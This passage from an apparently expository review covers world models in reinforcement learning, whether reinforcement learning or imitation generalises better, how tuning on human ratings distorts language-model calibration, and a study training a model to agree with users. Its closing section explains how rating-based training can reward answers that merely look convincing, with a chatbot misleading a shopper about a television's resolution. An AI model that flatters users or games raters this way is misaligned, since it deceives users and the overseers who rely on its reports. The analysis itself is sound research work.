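|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.36 | 6.8% | 10.8% |
| MuZero | 0.50 | 26.5% | 17.7% |
| MuZero with image reconstruction | 0.57 | 25.0% | 18.5% |

On new levels, the other two kinds of extra prediction helped even more, with scores of 0.63 and 0.64. Better performance in training does not fully explain the gains, because among agents that did equally well on the training levels, those with extra prediction generally did better on new ones. The benefit also depended on the variety of the data, and was almost zero with 10 training levels but large with 100 or more.

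Ankesh Anand and colleagues also decoded the agents' latent states into images. In a game called Chaser, ordinary MuZero's latent states gave the player's precise position only at the current moment, whereas the agent trained on reconstruction could predict it several steps ahead. The player's position affects the reward, so ordinary MuZero's predictions lacked information relevant to the task. The researchers suggest that in complex games it may be hard to learn from reward alone even the parts of the process that matter for the task.

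On the new tasks, however, extra prediction made almost no difference. It should have helped most there, because a new objective should be the hardest change for a value-trained model. After further training on the new tasks, the agents with reconstruction finished with somewhat higher success rates (97.5% against 94.1% in one set and 81.7% against 76.7% in the other), but they had no advantage over the retraining period as a whole.

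Ankesh Anand and colleagues offer several explanations. The agents' data came from the training tasks and may have been too narrow for an accurate general model. The model may also have given too much weight to features that mattered for those tasks. But the agents also had to discover what the new task rewarded, and the researchers suspect that this may have been the main obstacle. This added difficulty limits what the experiment can show about masked errors. An engineer who wants a warmer room gives the controller the new target, but MuZero was given no new target and at first could only plan with the reward and value predictions it had learned on the old tasks. Even with a perfect model of the arm, it would still have had to learn which movements now earned a reward.

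### Sudden changes to the rules

In his 2024 dissertation, *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Jonathan Balloch studied changes to the process itself. He compared three agents that learned to cross a small grid to reach a goal before a rule changed without warning. Dreamer fits a model to its observations and learns its policy from simulated experience. PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning method that doesn't use a model. WorldCloner, Balloch's own agent, represents its model as explicit rules, revises a rule when an observation contradicts it, and then practises in a simulation based on the revised rules.

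In one test, stepping on lava at first brought a penalty and ended the episode. Then the lava became safe, which opened a shortcut to the goal. WorldCloner adapted faster than PPO, and Dreamer never found the shortcut. In the opposite test, safe lava became harmful. Dreamer and WorldCloner adapted at the same speed, and PPO did not return to the best possible performance. In a third test, the key that opened the door changed, and Dreamer adapted fastest.

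Dreamer's failure probably has the same cause as the baker's refusal to try a price of €6. An agent that avoids lava never learns that it has become safe, but if safe lava becomes harmful, an agent that walks on it soon finds out. Fitting the model accurately before the change doesn't prevent this failure, because the model was right until the rule changed. Balloch also compared eleven methods of encouraging agents to explore. Agents using some of these methods found a similar shortcut and earned more than before the change, but agents using others never found it. The three-agent comparison is an average over three runs in very simple worlds, so the exact ranking may not hold elsewhere. The difference between pessimistic and optimistic errors is more likely to, because it has a clearer explanation.

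### Reinforcement learning and imitation in language models

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) studied a similar question in language models. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, they compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns a task by imitating examples, with reinforcement learning (RL). They used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model from Meta that handles text and images.

One task was a card game in which the model had to combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task was finding a route through city streets. The model trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and then had to use relative ones such as "slightly left". The instructions stated the rule in both tasks. The table gives the success rates under the changed rule. The navigation rates are for single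 steps of the route.

| Task under the changed rule | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

Reinforcement learning improved performance under a rule that the model had not been trained on, and imitation made it worse in every case. But the imitation-trained model's success rate of 1.3% is lower than guessing should give with so few directions to choose from, so it probably kept answering in compass directions. It may have stopped following the instructions without losing its spatial ability.

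The two methods differed in more than their objective. During reinforcement learning, the model received feedback on its mistakes from a checking program and could try again, and Chu and colleagues found that more rounds of checking led to better generalisation. They also started reinforcement learning from a model already trained to imitate examples, because this stabilised the format of its answers. They therefore compared further imitation with reinforcement learning that builds on some imitation.

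Imitation also differs from fitting a model to the process, because the imitator learns to predict what a demonstrator writes. In the card game, the process consists of arithmetic and the rule for the picture cards. A jack counted as 10 in every demonstration, so a network that has learned "a jack is 10" reproduces the demonstrations as well as one that has learned "a jack is worth whatever the instructions say". The first network can predict its examples perfectly and still fail when the rule changes. A model fitted to the process would have to predict whether any equation is correct under any stated rule. The experiment tested whether tuning generalises better than copying, but it did not include such a model, so how tuning compares with accurate prediction remains open.

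The two networks would also earn the same reward in training, since a jack was worth 10 in every rewarded answer too. So the advantage of reinforcement learning must have another source. Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal propose one in *RL's Razor* (2025). They found that reinforcement learning preserved a model's earlier abilities better than imitation did when both reached similar performance on a new task. The model forgot more the further its output probabilities on the new task moved from those of the original model. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers, so among the many solutions to a task it tends to find one close to the original model. Imitation can pull the model towards answers that it would hardly ever have given. This could explain why the model could still follow a newly stated rule after reinforcement learning, but not why its performance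 under that rule improved. That improvement suggests that the model also became better at arithmetic or navigation in general.

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Robert Kirk and colleagues compared imitation with human-feedback training on summarising and instruction-following tasks. Human-feedback training generalised better to new inputs, especially those that differed a lot from the training data, but it substantially reduced the variety of the model's answers. A model's answers to new inputs can therefore improve in quality while becoming less varied, and measuring quality alone would miss the loss of variety.

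Later work suggests that the gap depends partly on the training examples. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that imitation has generalised less well, and proposes to narrow the gap by filtering the examples. It also cites earlier evidence that small models trained to imitate a stronger model's answers can match or outperform reinforcement learning at reasoning. A developer who finds that imitation generalises badly should therefore check the examples before blaming the method. If the demonstrations had included several values for a jack, imitation alone could have trained the model to use the instructions.

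### Does success at many tasks require an accurate model?

Each task that a designer adds can rule out more false models, which raises the question of whether a system that succeeds at enough tasks must have an accurate one. *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, a 1970 paper by the cybernetics researchers Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, proves less than its title states. According to Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, the theorem technically establishes only that some optimal regulator always responds to the same state of the system with the same action.

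*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes Conant and Ashby's assumptions as strong. The regulator's goal is to minimise the entropy of its environment, which means making the outcome as predictable as possible. Conant and Ashby interpret the regulator's fixed rule as a model because it assigns an action to each state, but the rule may assign the same action to every state. If the best way to keep a tank's level steady is to leave a valve shut, the rule "always shut" counts as a model of the tank, even though it contains almost no information about it.

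Richens and Everitt consider an agent making a single decision that does not itself affect the environment, such as a diagnosis. Somebody then alters the environment by setting a variable to a new value, shifting it, or applying a random mixture of such changes. The agent knows what has changed and has to decide well without retraining. They prove that if it decides optimally after every such change, an observer can work out from its decisions which variables cause which, and with what probabilities, for everything that influences the outcome. This holds in all but finely tuned cases.

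Someone's decisions can reveal the probability she is using. Suppose a doctor has to say whether each patient on a ward is ill, and 80% of them are. With no other information, she says "ill". Then she learns that a treatment has cured a random share $q$ of the patients. The share still ill is $0.8(1-q)$, so she should switch to "healthy" when $q$ exceeds 37.5%. An observer who varies $q$ and sees her switch at that point can calculate that she estimated the original share at 80%. If she switched at 20%, her estimate would be 62.5%, and she would make worse decisions than necessary whenever $q$ lay between 20% and 37.5%.

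Other changes show which way causation runs. Suppose all the patients have received a drug that lowers fever. If the illness causes the fever, just as many patients are ill as before, and the doctor should stop relying on their temperature. If the fever causes the illness, the drug has made some of them healthy. A doctor who responds correctly to this change and every other change must have the causal relation right.

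The result also holds approximately for agents that are nearly optimal. When regret is small, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to it, and some weak causal links may be missing. The main objection is that the agent has to cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, which is more than most real systems face. Richens and Everitt expect that agents which cope with fewer changes have learned part of the causal model, but their theorem does not establish how large a part. The theorem also excludes decisions that affect the environment, such as those of a heating controller, although Richens and Everitt expect to be able to remove this restriction.

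The 2025 paper turns from changes in the world to changes in the goal, and it does let actions affect the environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, with fixed probabilities for what follows each action. The agent can see the current state, and its choices are not random. It receives goals made up of as many as $n$ sub-goals in sequence, or a choice between several such sequences. For every one of these goals, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. An observer who knows only how the agent responds to different goals can then estimate the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

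$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. For example, suppose a lever opens a gate with a probability of 70%, and the agent has to pull it 100 times. It can aim for either at most $r$ openings or more than $r$. If $r$ is 50, it should choose the second goal, and if $r$ is 90, it should choose the first. An optimal agent switches goals when $r$ is about 70, so the observer can find the probability by varying $r$ and seeing which goal the agent chooses.

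If an agent handles goals with up to 101 sub-goals and never falls more than 10% short of the best chance of success, the formula limits the error for this lever to about 7 percentage points. For an event with a probability of 1%, the limit is about 1.5 points, which is more than the probability, so the agent might treat the event as impossible. Richens and colleagues note that agents with imperfect success or limited horizons need not learn such rare transitions. This is a serious gap if the rare event is an accident.

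Long goals are essential. An agent that only ever has to reach a state in the next step can be optimal if it knows which action is most likely to succeed, even if it doesn't know how likely any action is. Its choices therefore reveal nothing certain about the probabilities. This agrees with the earlier finding that the false two-number model succeeds at a target of zero.

To test the theory, Richens and colleagues trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. As the agents learned to handle longer goals, the average error in the recovered model fell at about the predicted rate, even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. This suggests that good average performance may be enough to recover an accurate model, at least in a very small environment.

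Some of the theorem's assumptions are also unnecessary. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can't fully observe. Random choices make the recovered model less accurate, but the agent must still learn about its environment. Cifuentes also shows that it is enough for the agent to succeed at goals that combine only two sub-goal sequences, rather than at every goal of a given length. The number of these goals still grows exponentially with length.

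A more basic objection is that the agent need not contain a separate component that predicts the process correctly, even though the theorem proves that an observer could reconstruct the process from the agent's choices. Gros and Zanon's controller, for example, has an altered cost function that cancels the error in its prediction model. If somebody gave such a controller the right altered cost for every goal, it would always choose well and an observer could recover the true process from its choices, but the component that engineers call "the model" would still be false. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not show that an agent uses the encoded information to plan. The two ideas are easy to confuse because "model" can mean either a component that makes predictions or information that can be recovered from an agent's choices. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist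 Agents* (2026) remarks that the word's meaning remains surprisingly ambiguous in this field, and that researchers can view even a policy as implicitly containing a model of the world.

The theorem is also of limited use for deciding whether to trust a trained system. Its guarantee requires a bound on failure for every goal in a demanding set, and a long record of success at easier or more familiar goals does not establish that bound. A system that seems versatile may therefore still have an inaccurate model.

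An agent that succeeds at new goals may still fail when the world changes. Suppose the pressure and temperature in a boiler always change together within a single time step. An agent can plan for any goal if it knows how likely each combination is after each action, even if it doesn't know whether pressure affects temperature or the other way round. But if an engineer installs a valve that holds the pressure constant, the agent needs to know which affects which to predict the temperature. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with changed goals. A designer who follows the pragmatist's advice and broadens the objective would therefore have to include changes to the equipment as well as new tasks.

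### Good predictions without a coherent model

Two studies led by Keyon Vafa show that accurate prediction can also leave a system without a usable model, so fitting is not always the safe choice when the task or the world is likely to change.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained language models on turn-by-turn directions between points in Manhattan. The starting points and destinations came from records of taxi rides. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third from random walks through the streets. All three did very well by the usual standards, with nearly 100% of their predicted turns being legal. The model trained on shortest routes also found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of places.

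The researchers then checked whether the networks had learned a consistent map. Two routes that end at the same intersection should allow the same continuations to a given destination. On a test of this property, where the true map scores 1, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50. When the researchers reconstructed a map from the third network's routes, it contained streets with impossible orientations and others that would need flyovers. Random errors could not explain this, because routes from the true map with the same rate of random errors produced a map much closer to the real city.

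Legal next moves are weak evidence of an accurate model because many different situations allow the same moves. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. Ignoring the board can lead to an illegal move only when a column is full, so a program that picks columns at random still makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

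Detours had a similar effect on the taxi networks. The researchers sometimes replaced the proposed turn with the legal turn to which the network gave the lowest probability. For the network trained on shortest routes, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66% when they replaced 1% of turns, and to 6% when they replaced 10%. The network trained on random walks still completed about half its routes when they replaced three-quarters of its turns.

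That difference probably comes from the data, since all three networks had the same training objective. The network trained on random walks had seen many more ways of reaching each place. It also had the most training data and was larger than the shortest-route network, but the network trained on altered distances was as large as the random-walk network and handled detours no better than the shortest-route one. Varied data made the errors in the random-walk network's map much less harmful, although the map was still incoherent. These findings are compatible with the theorems about general agents, because the networks with the poorest maps could not reach their destinations after a detour and so lacked the broad competence that the theorems require.

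The taxi networks predicted routes, so they may have imitated drivers without ever fitting the street map. The second study comes closer to fitting the process. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits accurately, even in systems it had not seen. The researchers then trained it further on a small set of examples that gave the force on a planet at each point. If the network had learned Newton's mechanics, these examples should have been enough for it to predict other forces correctly. Its predictions were poor, and the formula that best described them was a nonsensical law of gravity that changed with the sample of solar systems.

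This method tests how a network extends what it has learned to a new question. In a more general version, the researchers repeatedly train the network on small artificial datasets that are consistent with a proposed model of the world, and check whether it gives similar answers for situations that the proposed model treats as the same. Networks that did better on this test also did better when trained further on tasks that depended on the proposed model. In the board game Othello, the networks tended to group positions by their legal next moves instead of by the arrangement of the discs.

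A poor result does not prove that a network lacks information about forces, because further training on a few examples may fail to use that information. Vafa and colleagues also left the pull between planets out of their simulation, so each planet follows an ellipse around its sun. Kepler predicted orbits very accurately from such ellipses without a law of force. If the network did the same, its predictions of position would contain no error, and only a test on forces would reveal that it had no such law.

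## What does training on human ratings do to a language model's predictions?

The networks in Vafa's two studies were trained only to predict. Tuning such a network on human ratings shifts its probabilities away from the ones that best predict text. Under ideal conditions, a short formula gives the size of the shift.

### How a reward changes a probability

Let $\pi_0(x)$ be the probability that the base model gives to answer $x$, $\pi(x)$ the probability after tuning, and $r(x)$ the reward, which is the estimated human rating. Human-feedback training with a KL penalty maximises

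$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[r(x)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi,\pi_0)$$

The penalty term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi(x)/\pi_0(x))$ over the tuned model's own answers. It is zero if tuning has changed nothing, and $\beta$ determines how much extra reward justifies a given departure. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best solution is

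$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\, e^{\,r(x)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out the short proof. The objective can be rewritten as $\beta \log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi,\pi^*)$. Only the second term depends on $\pi$, and it is best when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the base model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If the reward for the first answer is higher by 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the odds of the first answer grow by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, and its probability rises from 0.7 to about 0.95. If the reward for the second answer is higher by 1 instead, the probability of the first falls to about 0.24. A weaker penalty makes the change larger. With $\beta$ at 0.25, a reward higher by 1 for the first answer raises its probability from 0.7 to 0.99, and with no penalty the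 best solution gives the favoured answer a probability of 1. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and note that it happens even if the reward captures people's preferences perfectly.

The original 0.7 was a forecast, which anyone could check by collecting documents that contain such questions and counting how often the first answer follows. The new 0.95 combines that forecast with how much raters like the answer, and nobody can tell from the number alone how much each contributed.

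The distortion occurs even when raters are not misled. Suppose they always recognise the right answer, and give it a reward of 1 and any other answer 0. Suppose also that the model can't tell 100 questions apart, and for each one gives one answer a probability of 0.7 and the other 0.3. If the likelier answer is right on 70 of the questions, it earns an average reward of 0.7 and the other earns 0.3. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the formula raises the probability of the likelier answer to 0.84, although it is still right only 70% of the time. This happens because the 70% success rate is counted twice, once in the base model's probability and again in the reward.

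Real training may stop short of the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that the result describes what training approaches as it converges. In practice, adding an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance.

### An error or a different job?

The title of Korbak's paper refers to Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability given evidence. On this reading, the base model is the starting belief, the reward is the evidence, and the tuned model is the updated belief. In the simplest case, a developer removes every answer that contains a swear word and rescales the probabilities of the rest, which gives exactly the base model's forecast for text without swearing.

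A graded reward works in a similar way. If a rater approves of the first answer 74% of the time and the second 10% of the time, the first makes up about 95% of the approved answers. A perfectly tuned model therefore still correctly predicts the answers that would remain if someone sampled from the base model and kept only those the rater approved of.

A pragmatist could rightly conclude that the model now has a different task and has made no mistake, as long as nobody reads the 0.95 as the chance that the answer is true. If raters approved of the first answer because of its tone, it is still right only 70% of the time, and a hospital that double-checks only answers below 90% will let it through. Human-feedback training doesn't correct this, because raters see the answer but not its probability. The inflated probability is then a masked error, which appears only when somebody bases a decision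 on it.

### Predicting text and acting on instructions

The formula implies that a tuned model will be worse at predicting ordinary text. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Predicting vs. Acting* with two base models, Meta's Llama 2 and the open research model OLMo. They compared Llama 2 with two tuned versions, Llama 2 Chat and Tulu 2, and OLMo with its tuned version. The nine test collections included Wikipedia, web pages, scientific papers, news stories published after the models' release, and conversations with chat assistants.

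They measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the text that comes next. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The tuned models had higher perplexity than their base models throughout, even on conversations with assistants, the kind of text they had been tuned for.

Some of this loss results directly from the new training objective. In the two-answer example, the base model has a perplexity of about 1.8 on text in which answers occur at the rates it predicts. The tuned model's perplexity on the same text is about 2.5 because it assigns too little probability to the less popular answer. A rise in perplexity therefore doesn't show that the network has permanently lost anything.

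In the first of two further tests, Li and colleagues had Llama 2 predict the last word of a story passage and counted how many guesses it needed to reach the right one. This count depends only on the order in which the model ranks the words, so it would not change if tuning had merely exaggerated the probabilities.

| Llama 2 | Exact answers, base | Exact answers, tuned | Average guesses, base | Average guesses, tuned |
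|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 68.4% | 56.7% | 7.6 | 10.0 |
| 70 billion parameters | 67.6% | 66.5% | 6.2 | 8.6 |

Tuning had changed the ranking as well as the probabilities. In the second test, Li and colleagues trained both the base and the tuned models further on text from each collection. The tuned models still predicted worse than the base models, even on the chat collections, though they might have caught up quickly if their ability to predict had been intact and merely unused. Longer or different retraining might still have closed the gap, and the researchers claim only that recovery is not trivial.

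Li and colleagues suggest that tuned models follow an implicit blueprint. They sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts, adjusting the sampling so that wording varied about as much in the base models' answers as in the tuned models'. On average, the most common ten-token phrase for a prompt appeared in about 60% of the tuned models' answers, nearly twice as often as in the base models'. Long phrases also recurred in the same order. They call these phrases *anchor spans* and compare them to the bullet points of an outline, with freer text in between.

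The probabilities fit this account. When a tuned model continued its own text, its most likely next token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for a base model. On text written by people, the tuned models were slightly less certain than the base models. The tuned models were therefore most certain on the narrow range of text they produced themselves.

Li and colleagues also looked for signs of planning inside the network. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple formula applied to a network's internal activations, to predict tokens up to three steps ahead. It predicted the tuned model's future text more accurately than the base model's. This could mean that the tuned model plans further ahead, but the researchers acknowledge that repetitive text is easier to predict whether or not the model plans ahead.

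### Is the trade-off fundamental?

Li and colleagues argue that the conflict would remain even with better training methods. A system that writes long answers has to keep its next steps predictable, because one bad token can spoil the rest of the answer. If each token had a 1% chance of being a serious mistake, only about 5% of 300-token answers would contain none. A system that predicts documents, by contrast, has to preserve all the uncertainty about what a writer might do next. They conclude that a network of fixed capacity has to give up some of its ability to predict documents to get better at writing long answers, and vice versa.

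The two purposes conflict if a single set of probabilities has to serve both. But a language model's probabilities depend on its input, so one network could in principle give broad forecasts when it continues a document and focused answers when it responds to a user. The network would need capacity for both, so the argument depends on how much the focused answers take up.

The experiments don't isolate the effect of limited capacity. If it caused the loss, the larger model should lose less. The loss did shrink from about 12 percentage points in the smaller model to 1 in the larger when measured by the number of exact answers, but it was about 2.4 in both when measured by the number of guesses. Li and colleagues also did not train a model to predict documents and satisfy raters at the same time, so their tuned models may have become worse at predicting documents because nothing in the later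 training rewarded it.

Research suggests that at least some tuned models lose more calibration than they need to. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes a remedy that needs little computation, which is to blend the weights of a base model with those of its tuned version. It reports that the blends can be both more capable and more reliable than the tuned model. If so, the tuned model had room to improve on both. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), further fine-tuning at first restored calibration without reducing performance, but the two aims began to conflict when performance was pushed higher. These results support a trade-off in existing models but don't establish how much of it is unavoidable.

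### Calibration before and after tuning

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 made the effect of human-feedback training on calibration widely known. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, summarise this and related evidence as showing that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that tuning makes their calibration worse even when it improves accuracy. They also checked the public reports on recent releases from nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None reported calibration, so most recent measurements are of smaller models with public weights.

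*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why a base model would be calibrated even though nobody trained it to state its confidence. Suppose a model puts a probability of 70% on answers that are right 60% of the time. Lowering the figure to 60% would reduce its average prediction loss from about 0.696 to 0.673. Training that minimises this loss will probably make this correction, provided that the network can predict from the question how its answers will be distributed. The paper proves that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. Training for reward does not guarantee calibration, although it does not rule it out.

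The researchers tested the theory in more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each question, they sampled 50 answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including the small ones, but many tuned models were overconfident. Base models also became poorly calibrated on mathematics when they reasoned step by step, because they could not predict their final answer before working it out. Training on human ratings is therefore only one of several ways a model can lose calibration.

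*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six base models with their tuned versions on MMLU, a test of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. It uses the *expected calibration error*, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. If a model is 90% confident in a group of answers and 70% of them are right, the gap for that group is 0.2.

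| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

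After tuning, every model was more accurate but less well calibrated. The chat format, which labels the text as a conversation between a user and an assistant, accounts for a small part of the loss of calibration. The average calibration error was 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the tuned models without the chat format and 0.22 with it. But tuning included both imitation and later stages, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of human ratings.

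Two studies have examined the training stages separately. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the same Mistral model: the base version, one trained by imitation, and one also trained with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). DPO trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate model to estimate ratings. The DPO version was less well calibrated than the other two.

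In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested successive versions of Tülu 3, an openly documented model, on 22,267 factual questions. When the base model was at least 95% confident, about 4% of its answers were wrong, roughly as expected of a calibrated model. That share rose to 8% after imitation, 12% after DPO and 13% after training on automatically checked tasks. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) also found growing overconfidence at this last stage.

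The two studies differ on whether imitation does any harm. The theory predicts calibration only on questions like those in the training data, so imitation on other material could still make a model overconfident about trivia. Huang's numbers also call for caution, because one table shows a Mistral model's accuracy falling from 52% to 42% after tuning, while another shows it rising on both sets of questions. The paper also describes its preference data as AI feedback, so its results show the effect of tuning on preferences more than the effect of human judgement.

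Raters' preferences may make the problem worse. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite evidence that models that estimate ratings often score confident answers higher, whether or not the answers are right. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tested whether training a model to agree with users would damage its calibration. Sahoo gave the model Qwen3-8B a reward of 1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and 0.2 for hedging, plus a bonus for confident language.

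After 750 training steps, the calibration error on 1,000 MMLU questions rose from 0.097 to 0.103. This difference could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.38$), so the experiment did not show the collapse named in its title. The training may have had little effect because the model had already corrected the planted answer in two of three cases sampled beforehand. The test questions also contained no user's opinion, so a model that had learned to flatter users could still give sensible probabilities to options A to D.

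### Is the information lost or only not expressed?

Under the formula, anyone who knows the reward and $\beta$ can divide out their effect and recover the base model's forecast, turning 0.95 back into 0.7. Users don't have that information, so they need a simpler correction, such as *temperature scaling*. This divides all the log-probabilities by a single number, chosen on questions with known answers, and rescales the results. A temperature of about 3.4 turns 0.95 back into 0.7. But if the reward favoured the second answer and tuning lowered the forecast from 0.7 to 0.24, the same temperature raises it only to 0.42. Temperature scaling can't restore an order that tuning has reversed, and the story-passage test suggests that such reversals happen.

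Sahoo used a more flexible method called matrix scaling, which adjusts the four options separately and can change their ranking. Sahoo fitted it on 200 questions and tested it on 800 others. The calibration error of the model trained to agree fell from 0.107 to 0.042, and the untuned model's fell from 0.101 to 0.060. A control model trained on correct answers ended at 0.037. Sahoo interprets the small difference between the model trained to agree and the control as lasting damage. That interpretation is hard to sustain, because the model trained to agree ended up better calibrated than the untuned one.

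However, a low calibration error does not prove that a model's confidence still distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model can bring the error close to zero by giving every answer a confidence equal to its average accuracy. A model that is right on 70% of questions and assigns 70% confidence to every answer is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the mistakes. A better test is whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If tuning has made the model equally confident in both, temperature scaling can't restore the difference.

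Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked models directly for their confidence, as a percentage, after presenting each of the four options in turn as the model's answer. The average calibration error was 0.39 for base models and 0.61 for tuned models in the chat format. Three of the four options were wrong, and much of the error came from high confidence in these wrong answers. Earlier research had found that the stated confidence of tuned models was better calibrated than their probabilities, so the result seems to depend on how the researcher asks.

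The researchers then moved the same answer from the assistant's message to the user's and changed nothing else. The tuned models' confidence fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on how they expressed it, and their calibration improved. The facts were the same, so part of the overconfidence comes from the form of the conversation and not from missing knowledge. But a general drop in confidence would improve calibration in any test where most of the options are wrong, so the improvement doesn't show that the models got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

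Asking a question in only one way may also hide uncertainty. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared Llama 2 with its chat version and found that the chat version's answers varied more between paraphrases of the same question. A user who asks only once may therefore see a confident answer that would have changed with different wording. Asking in several ways could reveal some of the uncertainty that a single probability doesn't show.

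Huang and colleagues looked for the right answer inside the network using the logit lens, which converts each layer's activations into probabilities for the next token. In most layers, no token had a clear lead. In roughly the last 15% of layers, the winning token's lead grew sharply, and the pattern was the same for confident right answers and confident wrong ones. In more than a third of wrong answers, the correct token ranked below 50th. Linear probes did not detect the correct answer in the middle layers either.

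On this evidence, the tuned models did not contain the right answer in a hidden form when they were confidently wrong. Tuning seems to have made them more confident on questions they could not answer. But the logit lens detects only information in a form close to the network's output, and a probe can miss information it was not designed to detect. Huang and colleagues also examined each model's own confident mistakes, so the questions differed before and after tuning. To find out whether tuning removed an answer or hid it, they would need to examine questions that the base model got right and the tuned model got wrong.

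Huang and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which internal activations often distinguished true statements from false ones, so a network's activations may indicate that an answer is wrong even when the network has no better one. Developers can get information about the original forecast more directly from the base model. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses the base model to correct the tuned model's confidence. This works whether tuning has erased the forecast or only hidden it, but it requires access to both models.

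## Can human ratings reward errors that the rater cannot see?

Tuning on ratings distorts a model's probabilities even when raters always recognise the right answer. In practice, raters often fail to recognise it because they lack time or expertise, or see only part of what the system did. Training can then reward errors they miss.

A rater looks at an answer, or at a record of what a system did, and rates the result by how good they believe it is. Training then makes highly rated behaviour more common. A better result will usually get a higher rating, but so will a worse result that looks better, and the ratings don't distinguish the two.

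Which of them training favours depends partly on how well the raters can judge. If a share $a$ of the answers is right, and raters approve of a share $t$ of the right answers and $f$ of the wrong ones, the approval rate is

$$a\,t + (1-a)\,f$$

Suppose half the answers are right, and hurried raters approve of 70% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 55%. Raising accuracy from 50% to 60% lifts the approval rate to 58%. Making the wrong answers more convincing instead, so that raters approve of 50% of them, lifts it to 60%. With careful raters, who approve of 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, the same gain in accuracy adds 9 points, while a 10-point rise in approval of wrong answers adds only 5. The difficulty of each change also matters, because a system that has no means of finding the right answer can raise its approval rate only by becoming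 more convincing.

### Where the error lies

A rater who gives a bad result a high rating is mistaken about what happened. The system may or may not have made a false claim, and its own information may be right or wrong. Suppose a shopper needs an 8K television and asks a shop's chatbot about a model that has only 4K resolution.

| Case | Chatbot's information | Chatbot's claim | Shopper's picture |
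|---|---|---|---|
| The listing gives 4K, and the chatbot praises the screen without mentioning resolution | Right | Misleading but not false | Wrong |
| The listing gives 4K, and the chatbot answers that it is 8K | Right | False | Wrong |
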